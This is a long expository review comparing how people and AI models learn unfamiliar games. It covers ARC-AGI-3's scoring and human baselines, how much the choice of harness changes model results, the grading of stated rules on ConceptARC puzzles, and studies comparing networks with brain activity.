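The Atari agents each learned one game from scratch, and KataGo was trained only on Go, so language-model agents will not necessarily fail in the same ways. A language-model agent has already been trained on text about traffic when it first plays Freeway, and it can take a written explanation of what has changed as input.

The specialised agents control Atari games well until something changes, but language-model agents may fail at these games for different reasons. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on seven games where rewards are rare, without training it on any of them. At each step the model received four frames and a list of possible actions. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, it correctly identified goals such as fetching a key or jumping over a pit, but it consistently failed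 to achieve them.

In Freeway, GPT-4o did about as well as, or better than, conventional agents that had trained for hundreds of thousands of steps. This suggests that general knowledge can replace some practice, but the test used the normal game, so it can't show what the model would do if the cars were stationary. Agents trained for a particular game usually still beat general models when the game stays the same. In *AtariBench* (2026), which compares models that take images and text, these specialized agents came first in 14 of 16 games.

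General knowledge can also fail when the rules change. *CATArena* (2025) has language-model agents write programs that compete at games. It altered some of the rules, for example by reversing the ranking of poker hands, which makes many familiar strategies wrong. Some agents then failed to produce valid strategies. Reversing the rankings does not clearly make poker easier, however, so this is not a simplification test.

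*JAXtari* proposes testing models with general knowledge on its changed games, to find out whether common sense helps them cope with the changes. Such a test would have to control for the instructions. *AtariBench* warns that a small instruction about staying alive can change both how a model plays and its score, so a model might do better in a changed game because of its prompt rather than because it understood the change.

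## People and AI agents compared on unfamiliar games

The agents in those Atari tests had practised one version of a game for weeks of playing time before researchers changed it. To compare how people and agents learn, researchers need games that are new to both. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released 135 such games, called ARC-AGI-3. The best score by a leading AI model rose from under 1% at the launch to 99.9% in September. Part of that rise came from the software that connected the models to the games.

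### Games without instructions

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, an in-house studio made the games by hand. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help.

The opening message tells a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people received the same message, and both people and models received a list of the available actions.

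The designers relied only on *core knowledge*, a small set of expectations about the world that psychologists regard as basic. For example, objects persist and can collide, a shape can be inside another, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The games contain no words, numbers or recognizable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". The key and door in Dubey and colleagues' platform game would break these rules, but their version with plain colored blocks comes closer to following them.

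The games do keep other structure that their designers built in. Each has at least six levels, and the first is easy so that players can learn how the game works. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

The designers also wanted every game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. They treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. The private games' mechanics mostly differ from those of the public games.

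### How the scoring works

The score measures *action efficiency*, or how few actions a player needs to complete a level. For each level an agent completes:

level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 115%

Here a is the number of actions the agent took, and h is the median number among the people who completed that level. Squaring punishes waste, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. (The printed formula in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap as well, which would allow about 132%, but the text gives 115%.)

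Later levels count for more. The first has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on. An invented game with six levels shows how this works:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% (capped) | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 5 |
| 6 | 60 | not completed | 0% | 6 |

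The weighted average is about 55%. A second cap limits the game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 15 ÷ 21, or 71%, but this agent's score is already below that cap. The total score is the average over all games. An agent can therefore reach 100% only by finishing every level, although fast levels can make up for a slightly slow one.

ARC Prize changed the scoring in April 2026. Until then, the human baseline h was the second-best person's action count, and the score for each level was capped at 100%. ARC Prize found at least one level where an early choice, made without enough information, could prevent a player from achieving the lowest count, so the baseline there partly reflected luck.

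### What "solvable by humans" means

Members of the public played the games at a test centre in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and each had one attempt. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished it.

Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore applies to people collectively. Across the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another.

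The baseline also leaves out anyone who did not complete the level. In the public game sp80, two of twelve people reached the end, so only those two can set the baseline for its last level. An agent that matches the baseline on every level does considerably better than a typical participant.

### The first results and the failures behind them

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.40%), GPT-5.4 (0.20%) and Grok 4.20 (0.10%). Testers stopped a model once it had used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so any completed level earned at least 4%. Total scores this low mean the models left most levels unfinished.

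In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 records of play to find out why GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%. The analysts wrote out a strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare it with the models' written reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 did not normally reveal its reasoning, so the analysts took its explanations from separate runs in which they encouraged it to describe what it was doing.

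The most common failure was identifying what an action did without drawing a general rule from it. In a game called cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth step and had observed another key apply paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two into a plan.

The models also mistook the new games for old ones because of chance resemblances, even though the designers had removed every familiar picture. GPT-5.5 treated a game called ls20 as Breakout, and the two models misidentified other games as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. They then wasted actions on moves that would have worked in those games.

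In the third type of failure, a model completed a level without learning the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while mistakenly treating a click as a way to teleport its character. The game actually involved matching shapes and pushing. The first level could be completed despite this mistake, but the second could not, and the model never recovered.

This success clearly doesn't show understanding, but it also doesn't show a difference between models and people. Ten people played ka59, and three finished it. Two others completed only the first level, and three completed none. Their replays show what they did but not what they believed, so some of them may also have had a false theory of the game.

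### From 8% to 100%

By July the best verified score was 7.78%, from GPT-5.6 Sol. In September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a much larger jump, using two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the older part of a long session so the model can keep using it.

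| Model | Month reported, 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November and December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, TecStudio reported in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). The other figures for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the foundation's annual results.

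With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Many reports of the September result compared Sol's score with a 99.9% score for Astra, but Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra got that score with a different harness.

### How much the harness matters

The choice of harness made a larger difference to Astra than the amount of reasoning it was set to do.

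| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better in the provider's harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

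OpenAI had already noticed the effect with the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the model's reasoning between moves and condensing long sessions. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of the game cd82. No leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level.

Some of the early failures were therefore poor evidence about the models' ability to learn. People remember what they were thinking when they made their last move, but in the standard harness a model keeps only what it wrote down. This limit is the kind of irrelevant obstacle Millière and Rathkopf warn about, and removing it makes the comparison with people fairer. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

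Other harnesses supply more than memory. The one in Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026) requires the model to write the game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 99% with this harness on the public games, which are the easier ones. The researchers ran Fable 5 on any game where Opus 4.8 scored below 80, then kept the better result.

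The model's abilities clearly contribute to such a score, but the people who built the harness decided that the agent should form a theory and test it. Some of the structure supplied by designers is therefore in the agent system. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with its own agent system, and credits the design of the whole system as well as the model.

A harness can also help on some games and not others. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University developed one using three of the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one further game but left it at 0% on another. The improvement shows that the model could read the grid well enough to play, so poor perception did not cause its earlier 0%. The failure on the other game shows why the foundation doesn't accept a high score from a specially built harness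 as evidence of general ability.

### What matching people shows

At maximum effort in the provider's harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average it used 51.7% fewer actions per level.

Several usual alternative explanations do not fit this result. The model could not have memorised the private games, and they contained no familiar pictures or words for it to follow. Luck is also very unlikely, because the designers aimed to reject any level that random key presses would complete more than once in 10,000 attempts. A systematic search through all possible moves would take far more actions than people need.

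The remaining explanation is that Astra worked out the rules and goals from a small amount of play. This strongly supports the claim that Astra can learn a new puzzle game of this kind from less experience with it than most people who succeed. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games. Instead, leading models tended either to miss how a game worked or to play it in about as few actions as people do.

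It is less certain how new the games were to Astra. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes a system's earlier experience into account, and a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that on an earlier set of ARC puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colors in its reasoning although the testers had not told it which number stood for which color. It had probably been trained on such puzzles. This is less of a problem in ARC-AGI-3 because the private games have different rules from the public ones, but both use the same grid, keys and arrangement of levels.

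Results from a different kind of game make it less likely that the improvement is confined to this format. The research organisation Epoch AI had models play part of the board game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times. The models had the rulebook and were encouraged to take notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve with practice and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI has found that leading models score above the human median on average and occasionally match the best people. A high average doesn't show that a model learned through practice, because the model may have played well from the start.

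### Astra's private notation

In one game, Astra tracked several mechanisms that could change length and invented a shorthand for them in its notes. A plan might read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are color numbers. Another note, "9−=(39,4)", recorded where to click for one operation. ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and compact than those of other models.

The notes describe objects, their properties and the rules for changing them, roughly as a person might explain the game. An agent that had only learned which clicks tend to be followed by progress would have no use for such a description. The notes are therefore evidence that Astra builds a model of the game and plans with it.

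Astra's success on unfamiliar games is stronger evidence that it can play them than that it plays them as a person would. A person remembers roughly where a button is, while Astra writes down the button's exact coordinates. The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he treats these notes as a vindication of that view. But he also says the key question is how robust Astra's ability is, and he regrets that outsiders know so little about how the system works.

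In another test, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where patrols would go. ARC Prize regards this as the performance of the model and its tools together, since the human participants had no such tools.

### Differences between the players' situations

The participants didn't have a scratch pad either. Someone who has to remember the lengths of several mechanisms may forget one and spend actions finding it again. Astra could write everything down in the standard harness and keep its full reasoning in the other. Giving people pencil and paper would show how much of Astra's lead comes from this difference.

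People also have less reason than models to think before each move. For a person, pressing a key is often quicker than working out what it will do. The participants had a time limit of about 20 minutes per game, and the foundation paid them for finishing, not for saving actions. A model can reason at length before every move, and the score doesn't count that reasoning. Some of the difference in the number of actions may therefore reflect how much each player thought before acting.

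By other measures, such as cost, people were more efficient. The semi-private set, which the foundation uses to test commercial models, has 55 games, so Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. The foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. *ARC-AGI-3* deliberately reduces time, computing and risk to a single count of actions, which makes players easy to compare but hides such differences.

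People designed and selected the games for other people to solve. The foundation tested 414 candidates and kept 135. When players got stuck, the developers watched the replays to find out where, and often revised the game. Every game the foundation kept has a fixed goal that a newcomer can discover, predictable rules and an easy first level. A person or model that expects these features will save effort.

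The human players could rely on the same features, so the comparison can't show how well people or AI agents would do in a setting that nobody had designed for learning. ARC Prize acknowledges that the test has a narrow format and lacks the open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

### Rebuilt commercial games

Ying and colleagues compared people and models on 100 games that were closer to ordinary entertainment. A language model wrote simplified versions of popular games, and the researchers played and corrected them. The adapted games were still partly familiar. Twenty-five people compared some of them with the originals and rated the similarity of the mechanics at about 86 out of 100. The levels and layouts were new, but someone who had played Angry Birds would have known roughly what to do in the adapted version.

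The researchers recruited 106 people online, and each person played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played every game three times.

To combine the results, Ying and colleagues set the median human score in each game to 100, raised any score below 1 to 1, and took the geometric mean. The best model, GPT-5.2, reached 8.5. This measure is very sensitive to low scores. A model that matched the human median in half the games and scored 1 in the rest would have a geometric mean of only 10.

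The low averages combined two kinds of result. In 30% to 40% of the games, the models scored less than 1% of the human median. In most of the others, they reached 10% to 30%, and in a few easy games they beat the typical person. They did best in games that mainly required vision, averaging 15.5, and much worse in those that mainly required planning (3.6) or discovering hidden rules (4.2), although those last two groups together included only seven games.

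The models were too slow to play in real time, so the harness paused the game after every second. The model then received recent screenshots and its own notes, and chose key presses for each fifth of the next second. The pauses helped the models by giving them more time, and many spent at least 20 minutes on a game that people played in two. But the arrangement also put them at a disadvantage, because a model had to choose a full second of key presses before seeing the effect of the first, while a person could correct a bad jump halfway through.

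The models averaged only 5.9 to 8.2 even in games that needed little timing, so slow control does not explain most of the gap. GPT-5.2's mistakes in a liquid-sorting puzzle were also unrelated to speed. It kept trying to pour one color onto another, which the rules forbid. People tried this too at first but soon stopped.

Memory is a more serious possibility, given what happened with ARC-AGI-3. Each request included the model's notes and recent moves, but apparently not all its earlier reasoning. The newest published score seems to be for Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. It averaged 12.5 on the ten public games, compared with 5.9 for Opus 4.5 in the original harness. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a stronger harness can raise scores considerably. But the model had changed too, and with only ten games, the older model's margin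 of error ran from 2.1 to 16.9.

These scores do not measure current models. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, and later models reached nearly 100% by September. The published figures don't show how much those later models would narrow the gap with people on the commercial games, which add moving objects and time pressure.

### Comparing how players learn

Even a score based on action efficiency compares only how much play each player needed. Tsividis and colleagues went further with EMPA (Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent), a program they compared with 300 people on 90 simple games. Each part of EMPA corresponds to a hypothesis about how people learn a game.

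EMPA treats the rules of a game as a small program that it has to discover. It considers many possible sets of rules and uses probability theory to favor those that best explain what it has observed. If it hasn't yet learned what happens when its character touches a certain kind of object, it may make touching one a goal. It then simulates possible futures under the rules it currently favors and chooses a plan that should lead to that goal or to winning. As it learns the rules, it explores less and works more toward winning.

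Tsividis and colleagues also compared how the players behaved while learning, and report that EMPA reproduced detailed patterns in how people explored the games and improved at them. This is better evidence for a claim about cognition than the efficiency figure alone, because two players can need the same number of actions but use them for different things.

The researchers built EMPA's general assumptions in, so the experiment doesn't show that a machine would arrive at them by itself. It does support the idea that people learn games with assumptions of this sort, though a different program might also produce similar paths.

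Unlike EMPA, Astra evidently found its own way of describing each game. But it used half as many actions as the human baseline, so its exploration differs from a typical person's, at least in quantity. The foundation has published step-by-step records of all 342 human attempts at the public games. Researchers could use them to check whether people and models try the same objects first, make the same wrong guesses and get stuck on the same levels.

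## Solvers' rules, errors and internal representations

When a person and a model get the same score, even a full replay of their moves may not show whether they solved the task the same way. Researchers can also ask each solver what rule it followed, compare their mistakes, or measure activity inside the network or brain during the task.

### Grading the rule as well as the answer

ConceptARC is a collection of 480 small puzzles in the style of ARC, the test Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, one a changed version of the other. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The designers built the puzzles around 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside, and meant them to be easy for people.

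*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on the puzzles. The models received the grids either as images or as rows of numbers, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each color. In some runs they could write and run Python programs. Each model had to return the finished grid and a rule describing the change. The paper compared these answers and rules with those of people in an earlier study, who saw only images.

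The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Solver | Numbers | Numbers, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73 | – |

When given the puzzles as numbers, o3 did slightly better than people. The researchers then graded the rules by hand, calling a rule intended if it captured the concept behind the puzzle, unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit them. The next table covers only correct answers, and the models in it received numbers and could use Python.

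| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. People's rules more often referred to objects, such as shapes and lines, while the models' rules more often referred to cells, rows and values.

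### One puzzle and two rules

In one puzzle, the input is a line of colored cells and the answer is a single cell. One person's rule was "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input." Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them in ascending order and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fitted the examples and produced the correct answer.

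Three invented lines show how the rules can agree and then come apart.

| Input | Person's rule | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 3 5 3 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 4 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 2 7 | 2 | 4 |

Each number appears once in the last line, so Claude's rule ignores the order of the cells and returns 4. The digits are arbitrary labels for colors, and in the images people saw, no color is smaller than another.

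Other shortcuts did not depend on the digits. In one puzzle, the solver had to find the bottom shape in a pile. Claude looked for the color that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This works when other shapes cover part of the bottom one. It would have worked on all of that puzzle's test grids, so checking only the answers could not have revealed the shortcut.

Shortcuts also seem to have lowered the models' scores. When o3 got puzzles wrong in the number format, 52% of its rules fitted the examples but missed the intended concept. A rule can fit two or three examples by coincidence and then fail on the test grid.

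### When the score understates what a model has worked out

With images, the gap between answers and rules reversed. Using Python, o3 produced a correct grid for 29.2% of the puzzles but an intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced correct grids for 5.8% and intended rules for 23.5%.

The models had often recognised the concept but could not draw the answer. They misjudged the grid's size, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in about half of o3's image puzzles.

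When the puzzles were presented as numbers, o3 scored 75.6% but gave an intended rule for about 57% of them, whether or not its answer was correct. Its score therefore overstated its competence with numbers and understated it in the other format.

### How well the comparison with people holds up

In the main comparison, the models received numbers while people saw images. A person given rows of digits might also notice that the answer is always the second smallest, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that others had treated high scores in the number format as evidence of human-like abstraction, and they reject that inference. Their evidence is enough to reject it, but can't show how people and models would differ given the same information.

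The results with images partly answer the objection. About 30% of o3's correct answers to image puzzles still came with unintended or incorrect rules. But o3 got only about 140 image puzzles right, and a misread image can lead to a rule that looks like a shortcut.

For nearly 19% of the correct human answers, the rule was unclear or missing. Leaving these answers out raises the share of correct human answers based on an unintended or incorrect rule from about 7% to 9%. If all of them were based on such a rule, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the possibility makes the size of the gap between humans and o3 uncertain.

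The earlier study also collected no rules for people's wrong answers. People gave both a correct grid and an intended rule on about 54% of attempts, and they may have found the intended concept on others. Since o3's figure for all puzzles was 57%, the study does not show that people find the intended concept more often than o3 overall. It does suggest that people rarely reach the right answer using a rule other than the intended one.

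All three models date from 2025. In a smaller test, Beger and colleagues gave the newer GPT-5.2 puzzles from two ARC collections and replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "@". Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The symbols leave the puzzles unchanged, so they conclude that training had fitted the model too closely to the usual digits. But they tried only one set of symbols, and the experiment with locked doors and invented names showed that some meaningless labels are harder for a language model to work with than others.

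### Whether the stated rule is the one the model used

A model's stated rule might not describe how it reached its answer, so the researchers compared each rule with the grid the model produced. The two matched in over 90% of the cases they examined, including many in which the grid was wrong.

This makes it unlikely that the rules were unrelated to the answers. It can't establish that a model used its stated rule, because different rules can produce the same grid. In the invented lines above, an answer of 4 to "2 4 7" fits both the person's rule and Claude's.

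The rules also varied from run to run. When the researchers gave each model the same 48 puzzles three times, its overall accuracy hardly changed, but its rules got the same grade all three times on only about 55% of the puzzles. A single answer therefore doesn't reveal a method that the model always uses.

Models can also state something useful and then fail to act on it. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had eight reasoning models learn simple video games from text that listed each object's color and position. The best model needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. People then won the same level again in a median of 32 steps, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88.

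Some models had repeated their first winning route. One might go to a locked door, fetch the key and return to the door, even after its written reasoning had described going straight to the key. This repetition was less common in larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models. It still shows that a model can express knowledge in a written explanation without using it to choose its next action.

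A stronger test of a stated rule is whether it predicts the solver's answers to new grids for which rival rules give different answers. ConceptARC-100, a collection of 1,600 new puzzles, makes such tests easier because each puzzle is a program that can generate any number of grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) gave models three examples of each puzzle and ten test grids.

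Qwen3.5-27B did best, with 63% of its answers correct. It solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. A model that had found the general rule should have solved all ten, unless it made mistakes in applying the rule. With a 10% chance of a mistake on each grid, it would solve all ten only 35% of the time.

The researchers also trained a much smaller network, VARC, from scratch on the puzzles' examples. It fully solved 2% of the puzzles when given three examples of each, and 58% when given 24. With three examples, it had probably learned only part of many rules, and slips were not its main problem.

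### What counts as human-like, and the evidence from mistakes

Beger and colleagues count a rule as human-like if it captures the concept the puzzle's designers intended. This is a reasonable standard for these puzzles, since about 91% of the human rules that graders could classify met it. It covers which features a solver uses, such as objects and their positions, but not how the solver found the rule or the mistakes that people tend to share.

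In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) recorded 260 people as they worked on 75 ARC puzzles. The researchers gave participants three attempts at each puzzle and logged every change to the answer grid. Participants solved about 90% of the puzzles in a supervised experiment and 80% in a larger online one.

Many people made the same mistakes. In one puzzle in the online experiment, where people had to complete a rotating pattern, 54 answered correctly on their first attempt, but more gave one of three common wrong answers. Two people are unlikely to draw the same wrong grid by accident, so those who did had probably inferred the same wrong rule from the examples.

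People who gave the same wrong answer could reach it in different ways. In a puzzle about recoloring small groups of cells, most people who gave one common wrong answer went straight to it, but a few started over or tried something else first.

A fully human-like solver would therefore be misled by some of the same examples that mislead people. A model that always found the intended rule would be more accurate than people but less like them. Researchers could test for this similarity by giving models the same puzzles and counting how often a model's wrong answer matches a common human one.

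Existing results suggest that different concepts are hard for people and for models. Given the grids as numbers and access to Python, o3 solved 80% of the counting puzzles in ConceptARC, compared with 61% for people. On puzzles that require removing stray cells from a grid, o3 solved 47% and people solved 89%. Beger and colleagues found no significant correlation between how hard the concepts were for people and how hard they were for models.

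Part of this difference may come from how the solvers entered their answers. In a tidying puzzle, people could use a copy button to copy the whole grid and then change a few cells, while a model had to write out every number correctly. Formatting also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4's score without Python rises from 60.2% to 72.5% if answers in the wrong format count.

Ahn and colleagues found that grid size and the number of changes needed had no significant effect on how hard a puzzle was for people. Puzzles with more complex rules were harder, and people studied them longer before making a change. A fair comparison of people's and models' mistakes would let models copy and edit a grid in a similar way to people, so that the models' remaining errors would more clearly reflect how they understood the rule.

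### How models group puzzles internally

Each layer of a model represents the input as long lists of numbers, and researchers can measure how similar the lists for two puzzles are. If puzzles that share a concept have similar lists, that is evidence that the model detects what they have in common, even when the rules it states are unclear.

Mondorf and colleagues took these lists just after a model had read the third example of a puzzle. They averaged over eight sets of examples so that the details of particular grids would matter less. For each puzzle, they checked how often another puzzle with the same label was closer to it than a puzzle with a different label. A result of 50% would mean that the model's representations did not reflect the label.

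They tried several kinds of label, including the concept (such as inside or outside) and the operation (such as moving, removing or recoloring). For example, recoloring the objects inside a box shares a concept with removing them, but shares an operation with recoloring the objects above a line.

In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the figure reached 73.4% for operations and 64.5% for concepts. The model therefore grouped puzzles more by the operation they required than by the concept the designers had in mind. Visual resemblance explains little of the grouping by operation, because the figure for operations fell by less than two percentage points when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike.

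The result suggests that the model represents operations in a way that generalizes across puzzles with different pictures and rules. That is more abstract than a trick based on the order of the digits. But half of ConceptARC's concepts, such as copying and counting, are themselves operations.

The result also doesn't show that the model groups puzzles differently from people, since the researchers didn't ask people which puzzles were most alike. An independent annotator identified the intended concept in about 97% of the puzzles, but chose from a list of the 16 concepts. If people could group the puzzles however they liked, they might also group them by operation.

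It is also unclear whether the model uses these groupings to solve the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues describe the connection as correlational. They suggest shifting a puzzle's internal representation toward the recoloring group to see whether the model then recolors objects it would otherwise have moved.

### Comparing networks with brains

Brain scans offer a way to compare internal activity in people and machines directly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect and slightly delayed sign of brain activity. Researchers scan people while they play a game, then run the same moments of play through a network and record its internal activity. They use that activity to predict the signal at each point in the brain:

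predicted signal = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

Each a is the activity of one feature of the network, and each w is a weight. The researchers choose the weights that best predict the signal in one part of the recording, then measure how closely the predicted and actual signals correlate in the rest.

Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, scanned six people for four and a half hours each as they played Pong, Space Invaders and the driving game Enduro. The study also used a deep Q-network, the kind of agent Mnih and colleagues introduced, which had learned each game without human play.

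The network's activity predicted signals in brain areas involved in vision, spatial processing and movement. It predicted them better than raw pixels, a network trained only to compress images, or a deep Q-network trained on a different game did, with an exception in one participant. The match therefore reflects more than the simple visual content of the screen. In Pong, the features that best predicted brain activity also carried the most information about the positions of the ball and paddles.

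Medical Xpress (2021) reported that the similarity implied that the agent may solve these tasks much as the brain does, but a correlation with brain activity does not establish this. The scores also differed. In Pong, the agent won by about 17 points on average, while the averages for the six participants ranged from a 3-point loss to a 1.5-point win, according to Cross and colleagues. This difference does not rule out similar processing.

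Suppose, for example, that an area of a Pong player's brain tracks the height of the ball, while an agent tracks only the height of the opponent's paddle. In the normal game, these heights are almost perfectly correlated, so the agent's activity would predict the brain signal very well even though the person and the agent were following different objects.

Scanning people while they play the LazyEnemy version could distinguish these possibilities, because activity that tracks the ball would keep changing after the opponent's paddle stopped.

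The method of choosing weights also makes a match easier to find, because it can give large weights to a few features that resemble the brain signal and very small weights to the rest. The agent may rely on those other features to choose its moves. Showing that the agent and the brain share a mechanism would require evidence that corresponding features play the same role in each, for example that disrupting them causes similar mistakes.

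In Enduro, the agent partly resembled people. The sky changes color with the weather and the time of day, but this does not affect how one should drive. Activity in people's parietal cortex, an area that helps link vision with action, tended to match the network features that did not vary with these changes. But most of the network's features still carried information about them, and Cross and colleagues note that such agents cope badly with visual changes they did not meet in training.

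#### Learning the rules of a game

To play a new game, a person has to learn its rules as well as track its objects. *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning* (Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues, 2023) compared brain activity with EMPA, the program that learns a game by forming a theory of its rules. Thirty-two people each learned six simple games in the scanner.

Tomov and colleagues conclude that areas at the front of the brain represent a theory of the game, which shapes predictions in visual areas. When something contradicts the theory, the visual areas register the error, which prompts the player to revise the theory.

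This comparison comes closer to testing a mechanism because EMPA predicts when a player should be surprised and revise their theory of the game. A network that only tracks positions makes no such prediction. But another program that revised its beliefs at the same moments would predict much the same brain activity, even if it stored the rules in a different form. Surprising events also tend to draw attention, which could affect visual areas whether or not the player revises a theory.

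Botos and colleagues used the same recordings to test language models. The language models' strongest correlations with brain activity were about 0.07 to 0.10, in visual areas. Those of agents trained only on the games stayed below 0.015. Untrained copies of the language models also did much worse than the trained ones, so the match depends on what the models learned and not just on how they are built.

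A correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation in the signal. Brain scans are noisy, so even a perfect model's correlation would be well below 1. Botos and colleagues could not easily estimate the highest correlation a model could reach, because each person's game unfolded differently.

Their tests also limit what the match can show. They recorded each model's activity before it wrote any reasoning or chose a move. Neither removing 90% of the earlier observations nor telling the model more about how such games work made much difference. The researchers conclude that the models represent the current state of the game in a way that partly resembles the brain, and that the results do not show similar planning or learning.

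The language models also predicted brain activity far better than the representation of EMPA's theory did. This is weak evidence against Tomov and colleagues' account, because that representation encoded the rules of a game but left out EMPA's planning and exploration. The language models' input also included the position of every object, which would help predict activity in visual areas.

DeepSeek V4-Pro came closest to people in how many steps it needed to win a level for the first time, but the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B best predicted people's brain activity in every group of brain areas.

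## Agents that play without a score

Solvers' rules, mistakes and internal activity are evidence of how they play a game, but not of why. To study motives, researchers can remove the score. People often explore a game when nobody is scoring or paying them, and some agents also make progress without points. An observer could easily conclude that both act out of curiosity.

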